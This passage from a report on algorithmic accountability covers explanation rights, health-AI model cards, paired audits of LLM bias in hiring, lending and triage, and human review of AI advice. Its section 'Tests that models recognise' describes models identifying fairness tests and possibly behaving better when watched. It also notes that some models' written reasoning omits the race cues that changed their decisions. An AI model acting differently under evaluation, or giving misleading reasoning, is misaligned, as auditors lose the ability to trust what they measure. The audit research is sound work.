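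In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually used to reach that result from the customer's data. A formula or a technical account of every step would not be enough, because the customer must be able to understand the explanation. The Court suggested that an agency could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

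Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company withholding information because it is a trade secret or concerns other people must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision generally ruled out access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that national law can't do this. This is a sensible compromise, because the company no longer judges its own claim and a competitor can't get the model by applying for a phone contract. But few people would go to court over €10 a month, so the ruling's effect will depend largely on whether data protection authorities act on ordinary complaints.

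The same refusal could therefore produce different letters. A US bank could tell the applicant that their income was too low for the loan. A European bank might explain that one recent application instead of five would have been enough. (The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems.)

### A label for hospital software

A hospital choosing a model for thousands of patients needs facts about the model and has little use for the reasons behind one score. In 2023, the US government required developers to supply those facts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

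ONC's 2023 rule, known as HTI-1, covered tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. Developers didn't have to include such tools in their products, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Those that did had to give users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Together these made up what people came to call a model card. They included:

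- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the tool's unsuitable uses to the disclosures, and says users had to be able to access a plain-language description from within the software. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

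Readers can spot a bad proxy from a card like this without seeing any code. If the card for the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had listed its output as "expected spending next year", a purchasing committee could have asked whether spending was what it wanted to predict. Someone would still have had to read the card and notice the problem.

#### The case for removing it

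ONC came to doubt that anyone read the cards. In December 2025 it proposed to "fully remove" the requirement, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. A letter from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quotes and disputes ONC's four reasons (California Department of Justice, 2026). ONC said that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards. It said it had found no research showing that they improved how health organisations evaluated AI, and no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It also said that technology companies outside the certification programme didn't have to produce them, and that it expected developers to innovate more with less paperwork.

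Bonta replied that hospitals badly need this information. His office began asking California hospitals about their decision tools in 2022. Many had relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and reported that "proprietary walls" hid important details. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta also argued that without this information, hospitals would find it harder to obey the Affordable Care Act, which requires reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. If the cards were hard to use, he wanted ONC to improve them.

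Neither side had good evidence about the cards themselves. Developers had been supplying them for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, which left little time to study their effects. California's inquiry began before the requirement took effect, so it shows that hospitals lacked information but not that the cards supplied it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but people can hold that view without ever opening a card. Thirty-six health systems were using the coalition's own model cards, which suggests real demand but also gives ONC some support for leaving the matter to voluntary schemes.

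ONC's argument about clinicians seems to me­asure the wrong readers.

A committee deciding whether to buy a tool has reason to look up its training data, even though a doctor on a night shift does not. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal and that some made this point.

#### Where the rule stands

ONC's final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). ONC had proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria but cut only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removed the model card requirement in full, along with the duty to manage a tool's risks, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory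 Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from removing model cards.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with only one possible vendor may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

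### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Developers often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, violate privacy or help people cheat. How serious these risks are depends on what they disclose and to whom.

Trade secrecy is a weak objection to giving notice or disclosing most of the facts on a model card, because a competitor can't rebuild a model from its intended use and error rates. Giving reasons for many decisions is riskier. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who can repeatedly query a model and collect counterfactual explanations, which describe what changes to the input would have changed the decision, can build a close copy of it. A refused applicant can't do this with a single letter, so a bank can largely protect itself by limiting how many explanations each person can request.

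Disclosures and explanations can also compromise privacy. Reza Shokri and colleagues found in 2021 that some kinds of explanation can help an attacker work out whether a person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on the records of HIV patients, that would reveal a diagnosis. Some explanation methods leaked much more than others, so a hospital can reduce the risk by choosing one that leaks less. It should also avoid explaining a score by showing similar past patients or publishing error rates for groups so small that readers could identify someone.

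Gaming is a problem when people can change an input without changing the outcome it predicts. If the bank reveals that it counts recent credit applications, the refused applicant can wait a few months and reapply with the same income and perhaps the same risk of default. Paying off debts would also improve many applicants' scores, but it would make them safer borrowers, so the bank has good reason to encourage it. In hiring, applicants can easily add words to a résumé once they learn that software looks for them, but they would have to qualify as nurses to meet a disclosed requirement for a nursing licence.

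Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested decision rules designed to resist gaming. In a field experiment in Kenya, they used a smartphone app that imitated digital lending and paid people according to how they used their phones. Rules that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour worked better than conventional ones when participants knew the rules. A lender worried about gaming could therefore rely less on inputs that are easy to fake. Keeping the inputs secret protects a weak model only until applicants work them out, and those who can pay an adviser will usually work them out first.

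## Paired tests of whether models treat identical cases alike

An outsider can check a model for unequal treatment without knowing how it works or trusting its explanations. In a paired test, researchers submit two applications or cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. If the model regularly treats one version better, differences in qualifications can't be the reason.

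The method comes from field experiments on employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and reported in 2004 that typically White names drew 50% more callbacks than typically Black ones. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

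Models are easier to test than employers because a model normally keeps no memory of earlier requests. Researchers can send it both versions of a case and compare the answers directly. A recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under forty names, so field researchers have to vary their applications and compare averages.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to fourteen language models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 complete pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The researchers asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether one candidate should get a phone interview. The prompt didn't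 mention fairness.

In this table, a positive gap favours White-named candidates.

| Model | Callback rate | Pairs where only the White-named candidate got a callback | Pairs where only the Black-named candidate did | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
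| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |
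| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |

GPT-3.5, from May 2023, favoured White names by about as much as the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did. Of the thirteen later models, four (GPT-5.4-mini to Claude 3 Haiku in the table) had gaps small enough to be due to chance, and the other nine favoured Black names. The results for Gemini and Grok are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once.

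The results for gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women. Most of those gaps were below 2.2 points, but Claude 3 Haiku's was 5.80. With an average callback rate of 25%, that gap means callbacks for about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79 for men. This is the only ratio in the study below the four-fifths threshold, and the lowest ratio for race is about 0.93.

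Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training. The results for OpenAI's models are consistent with this, going from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to almost zero. But the study didn't test the cause, and it included only one model from the 2023 generation.

### From discordant pairs to a gap

GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs, which say nothing about which group it favours. The other 1,396 pairs are discordant, meaning that only one candidate got a callback. The gap is the difference between the two kinds of discordant pair, divided by all pairs:

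(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such a split. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 698 would fall on each side. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

By chance, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so chance is very unlikely to explain a value of 185.6. The test assumes independent pairs, but each advertisement supplied four. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

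A small test can miss a gap like this. An employer that tried 200 pairs on GPT-3.5 would expect about twelve discordant pairs, split roughly eight to four. The test statistic would be 0.75, and the employer might wrongly conclude that the model ignores names. The employer would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and about 8,000 for the same chance of detecting GPT-4o-mini's smaller one.

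The number of discordant pairs also matters. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant race gap, but it called back only one candidate in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. Because it called back so few people, nearly half of its callbacks went to a candidate whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Either the name or randomness in the model decided those cases. A rejected applicant could reasonably object to that even without a significant race gap.

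### Older models, different outputs

One of the best-known results before Gao and colleagues' study pointed strongly in the opposite direction. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe tests they had published in 2024 on three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match a job description's. They put different names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and took the closest 10% for each job. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men's names never had the advantage over White men's.

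The 85.1% is a share of tests and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. To reflect the US population, the study used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, so some of the effect may come from how common each name was. Still, embedding models don't follow instructions or answer questions, and developers may never have applied their work on chatbot fairness to them, so an employer that uses one to shortlist résumés can't rely on a test that found a chatbot fair.

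The result of a paired test also depends on what the models are asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models three questions about the same 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models were about 14% more likely to recommend hiring women than men, and they generally rated women as better qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less pay on average. An auditor would have reported a bias against men after asking only about hiring, but a bias against women after asking only about pay. The models included GPT-3.5, so the preference for hiring women probably didn't begin with the 2024 generation.

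Newer work still finds gender gaps in models' salary estimates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

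But these versions differed in wording as well as gender. The male ones described the candidate with words such as "decisive" and the female ones with words such as "empathetic", and some phrases, like "technical lead" and "people manager", could describe different jobs. A second experiment on 300 résumés tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of the four acting as the senior expert.

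This helps explain why GPT-4o-mini favoured women for callbacks in Gao and colleagues' study but gave men higher salaries in the main experiment by Keita and colleagues. When the wording stayed the same, a male name didn't significantly change its salary estimate, so the salary gap seems to have come mostly from the descriptions. That is still a problem if people describe equally good men and women differently, but removing names from résumés wouldn't fix it.

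### When the prompt changes the result

Telling a model not to discriminate, as many employers would, can fail to prevent bias when the prompt includes realistic details. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-bias instructions. With any of them, gaps in interview rates were close to zero in simple tests. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture. One model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2% to 11%, and three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6% to 9%. The largest gaps reached 12%, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

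Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, except when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, which may have contributed to the gap.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which one model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names would not have eliminated the bias, because some models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions.

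Changing the model internally did work. The researchers compared the numbers inside a model as it processed text about Black and White people, or men and women, and took the difference between the two groups' averages as a direction. While the model screened résumés, they reset the numbers' position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. Gaps then fell below 2.5% in every case, with little loss of general ability in most models. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

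The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the result, though not always in the same direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models that can run on an ordinary computer. Assertive words such as "competitive" lowered the models' recommendations for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered their recommendations for Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates. The effect came mainly from stating the candidate's race or gender outright, which few résumés do.

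### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave unusually well if it can recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When they showed a model four copies of one profile under names associated with different races, it ranked them equal every time. The models called such a request a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked what it was for.

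The ties show little about whether the models were hiding a preference, because the models also ranked the copies equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. To disguise the test, the researchers therefore gave the four candidates profiles of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. In this version, only about 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned a fairness test.

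None of the 36 planned comparisons of race and gender groups showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, the data ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 ranking places for Black-named candidates. The data for lending and triage ruled out only larger differences. When the models rated hiring candidates one at a time, Black names had a slight advantage, in the same direction as in Gao and colleagues' study, but it was not significant after correction.

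The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found the opposite effect in *Can AI Judge You?*, which examined whether four other models were ready for use in hiring. Two of those models picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. Tests of race and gender alone would miss this problem, but employers can reduce it cheaply by running each comparison in every order.

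Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect, but some individual scores were far apart. One model gave a weakened IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. An average gap of zero can therefore hide a serious problem for one applicant. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, so they don't show how common large differences are.

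### Emergency patients

In medicine, paired tests change the description of a patient but keep the symptoms the same. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which nine models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 patient backgrounds. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

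*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5, with 500 cases and added a version of each with no label. GPT-5's recommendations varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for GPT-4o. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* covers three Chinese models, one of which suggested that women needed less pain medication.

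These results seem to conflict with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no significant gap in triage. Much of the difference probably arises because Vohra and Ravikiran changed only a name, while the medical researchers stated the patient's background outright. Hospital records often include this information, so stating it may be the more realistic test for medicine.

Identical treatment is also a less reliable standard in medicine than in hiring. A doctor might sensibly change the discharge plan for a patient with nowhere to sleep, and sex affects the likelihood of many diseases. Income is harder to defend as a reason for withholding a scan. A paired test in medicine therefore has to rely on doctors' judgement or clinical guidelines to determine which differences are appropriate. More care isn't always better, because an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and an unnecessary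 psychiatric assessment can be insulting.

### Mortgage applicants

In early tests of mortgage decisions, researchers told the model the applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo, using 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real ones, and found racial disparities. Cook and Kazinnik also found gaps between applicants who differed only in their stated race.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 8,373 pairs of loan applications that left out the applicant's race but differed in neighbourhood. The first application in each pair was a real one that a US lender had refused, from an area with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The second moved the applicant to a mostly White area of the same city region with a similar income level, and kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same.

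Three of the four models refused the minority-area version of an application significantly more often than the White-area version. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the same applicants in White areas. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions almost equally often but gave different reasons. In the same New York comparison, it listed "Other", a reason applicants can't correct or dispute, in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic areas and 7.7% for White ones. A model adapted for finance cited poor credit history more often for minority areas, even though the prompts contained no credit history.

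Anti-bias instructions were unreliable here too. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the same instruction slightly increased another model's gap. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points.

A bank shouldn't assume that its own system would show gaps this large. Agarwal and colleagues gave the models no credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood more influential. They also used small models with a prompt format those models weren't trained on, and they stated the area's minority share in each application. A lender could leave out the minority share, but it would still need to test the address as a possible proxy.

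### Equal treatment and equal results

A paired test can show that a model treats people differently because of a particular cue, under the prompt and settings used. In US legal terms, this is mainly evidence of disparate treatment. It provides much less evidence about disparate impact, because using identical résumés removes every real difference between groups of applicants.

Suppose a screening tool rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their work history, and 30% of the women who apply have such a gap but only 5% of the men. The tool would pass a paired test, since changing the name on an application never changes the result. It would still accept 70% of women and 95% of men, an impact ratio of 0.74. The employer has to compare acceptance rates among its actual applicants to find that problem.

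Paired tests don't measure accuracy. A tool that approved everyone or rejected everyone would show no gap between paired applications. Roy and colleagues found that some models gave the same yes-or-no answer even after required qualifications were removed from the résumé, so a hiring test should vary relevant skills as well as names.

The effect on real applicants also depends on how the employer uses the model's output. A small difference in scores may change nothing if recruiters interview almost everyone, but it can decide who gets an interview if they see only the top few. Recruiters may correct a biased recommendation or, as experiments on human review suggest, follow it. All of these studies tested models directly rather than complete commercial products, such as the Workday software that is now the subject of a class action.

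### When the gap favours a disadvantaged group

Several of these models favoured Black or female candidates, and most AI guidelines don't say how deployers should respond. Gao and colleagues argue that a gap in either direction violates equal treatment. The opposing argument is that a small advantage at one stage might offset a disadvantage at another. If human recruiters still prefer White names by about two points, a screening model with a one-point preference in the other direction could narrow the gap in final results.

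That argument is a weak defence of the gaps found so far, because nobody chose them for this purpose. Their size depends on the model and can change when an employer adds a paragraph about its culture. The benefit also goes to people whose names or colleges reveal their group, who aren't necessarily those who have faced the most discrimination. A Black applicant with a typically White name might gain nothing. A White or male applicant who loses an interview because of a name has a legitimate complaint, and US discrimination law protects those applicants too.

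Keita and colleagues cite a large study in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. A guideline that excused any gap favouring women could miss the harm to Black men, so guidelines should require separate results for combinations of race and gender.

A hiring guideline should probably set the same limit on the gap in callback rates whichever group it favors, for example one percentage point. The employer should test several thousand pairs with its own prompt, job advertisements and output format, and repeat the test whenever any of these or the model changes. If the gap is over the limit, a sensible first step is to hide names, then test again for remaining cues, such as colleges and clubs. An instruction to be fair shouldn't count as a repair until a new test shows that it worked.

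An employer that wants to help a disadvantaged group can still do so openly, for instance by advertising more widely or by replacing a requirement that excludes many good candidates. Managers can then explain the policy, check whether it works and make sure it is lawful, which they can't do if they don't know their software favors a group.

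## Experiments on human review of AI recommendations

If a model favours some applicants because of their names, a recruiter who reads the same résumés could correct it. Nearly every guideline relies on such corrections and calls for a person to be able to overrule the system. Experiments are a good way to test this safeguard because researchers who write the AI's advice themselves know when it is wrong and can count how often people correct it.

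### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct an error only by noticing it, knowing a better answer, having time to look and being free to disagree.

Biased recommendations can be hard for reviewers to notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100 after training on 1,000 earlier applicants. The main risk is that it rates some people below their actual suitability, but a reviewer who sees a score of 41 doesn't know that person's actual suitability either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes the general point that recognising a biased decision requires knowing what the unbiased one would have been. The reviewer may also be unsure which standard to apply, since the developer's statistical measure of fairness can differ from what discrimination law requires.

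Reviewers often have little time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the *Financial Times* that overseers "have many cases to review", according to the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Reviewers may also have formal authority to disagree but little practical freedom to do so. For example, a reviewer whose manager counts cases per hour has a reason to agree if agreeing takes one click and overriding requires a written explanation.

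### A biased adviser in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased AI advice about whom to interview. Many employers depend on them to do so. A 2024 survey cited in the paper found that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

The experiment produced usable data from 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five résumés, all from men. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with work histories that other people had rated about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him, so every remaining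 choice included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants first chose candidates without advice. They then saw three sets of simulated AI recommendations in random order: one unbiased, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderately biased set either copied the rates at which real embedding models had favoured White candidates or reversed them. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

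| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
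| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, people showed no significant preference between the groups. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched its bias almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted it somewhat but still followed the advice about nine times out of ten. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who called the advice poor still shifted their choices a long way towards it when it strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Those who called it unimportant mostly resisted severe bias when it matched common stereotypes, but not when it contradicted them.

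Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. The test measures how quickly someone pairs words or pictures of different races with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking it first seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%. For high-status jobs, for example, people chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% increase is a trend that needs to be tested in another trial. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, which suggests that any benefit came from being reminded of stereotypes by taking it.

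The experiment shows how easily advice sways people, but it did not test their judgement very hard. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so following the advice never meant passing over a clearly better one, and using it to break a tie was reasonable. Participants also could not recognise a pattern from one list of five. A recruiter who sees two White men recommended for one job has no reason to be concerned. Finding the bias requires adding up the recommendations over hundreds of jobs, which individual reviewers are badly placed to do.

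### Professionals who had a warning

Reviewers might do better if they were professionals and knew that the system could discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Their experiment is one of the few to cover lending as well as hiring.

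The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then acted as employers or lenders, choosing one applicant from each of twelve pairs drawn from this group. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

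The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each trait affected an applicant's grade, with two plus signs beside "male" in one example. People still followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and human review did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because reviewers could also override it to suit their own preferences. Before making choices, 51% of the professionals had said they preferred male applicants, and 60% had said they preferred Germans.

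Money may explain part of this. The generic models were right about 91% of the time on the researchers' data and the fair ones about 85%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. A professional who wanted to earn more therefore had some reason to trust the generic model. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Real employees face the same conflict with more at stake, and a policy that merely allows them to disagree does not remove that conflict.

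The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an early account of the same experiment, describes the reviewers as largely ignoring the AI's advice. This does not fit well with the idea that people blindly obey machines. The advice influenced these professionals somewhat, but their own preferences still affected their decisions. A guideline that addresses only blind trust would miss reviewers who overrule a fair system for bad reasons.

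### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

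Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that the model had relied on. When the model was biased, the highlighted areas could be irrelevant, such as bone, which should have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This was a slightly smaller drop than with biased advice alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be systematically biased.

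On these figures, a hospital would gain overall if fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice, because 2.9 × 0.8 is close to 11.3 × 0.2. But the losses would fall on the patients affected by the bias, here the oldest, and an average across all patients would hide those losses.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by wrong AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on six cases. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.

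Results for explanations are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the research, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, not a significant further gain. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people without medical training who had misread a radiology report sometimes corrected themselves after seeing an explanation for an AI's wrong answer. Explanations can evidently help people who stop to think about them, but a hospital shouldn't count on staff doing so at the end of a shift.

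### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies make it easier to adopt bad tools.

The experiments above and some evidence on overrides largely support the first point. Reviewers often overrule algorithms in the wrong cases, and can add bias when they do. There are exceptions. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff at a US child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. These workers knew the work well and could consult other records, so they had a basis for disagreeing with the score.

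Green also argues that a rule requiring human review can protect the organisation that adopts it. An agency criticised for using a flawed tool can answer that a person makes the final decision, and that may be enough to keep the tool in use. If a decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer who approved it, even though managers chose the system and the reviewer may have had four minutes and no information about how the model worked. The experiments don't measure how often this happens, but the incentive is plausible because a reviewer costs much less than repairing or withdrawing a tool.

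Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. A bank has no equivalent of democratic approval, except perhaps its regulator's. But it could easily test its human oversight before launch by giving underwriters files with known errors and seeing how many they catch.

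### Better designs for review

Defenders of human review can reply that most experiments test poor versions of it. Several designs might do better.

One way to reduce reliance on wrong AI advice is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar ways of slowing people down in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants. People relied less on wrong advice than when they were just shown an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Managers who choose software by asking staff what they like may therefore choose a less effective design. The order may matter less when the advice is mostly good. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed cases about equally well whether they saw an AI's opinion before forming their own (85%) or after (82%), and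 both groups did better than doctors without it (75%).

Another approach is selective referral, in which people review only the doubtful cases, as when banks send applications with middling scores to an underwriter. This gives reviewers more time for each case. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested such a method on past breast-screening records in 2023. It cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two doctors, without missing more cancers. The weakness is that a model can make confident errors, as the care-management score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues did with some very sick Black patients. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the confident decisions. In consumer credit, *Crediting humans* proposes a separate role for people in handling special cases, which would cover applicants whose circumstances the usual data describe poorly.

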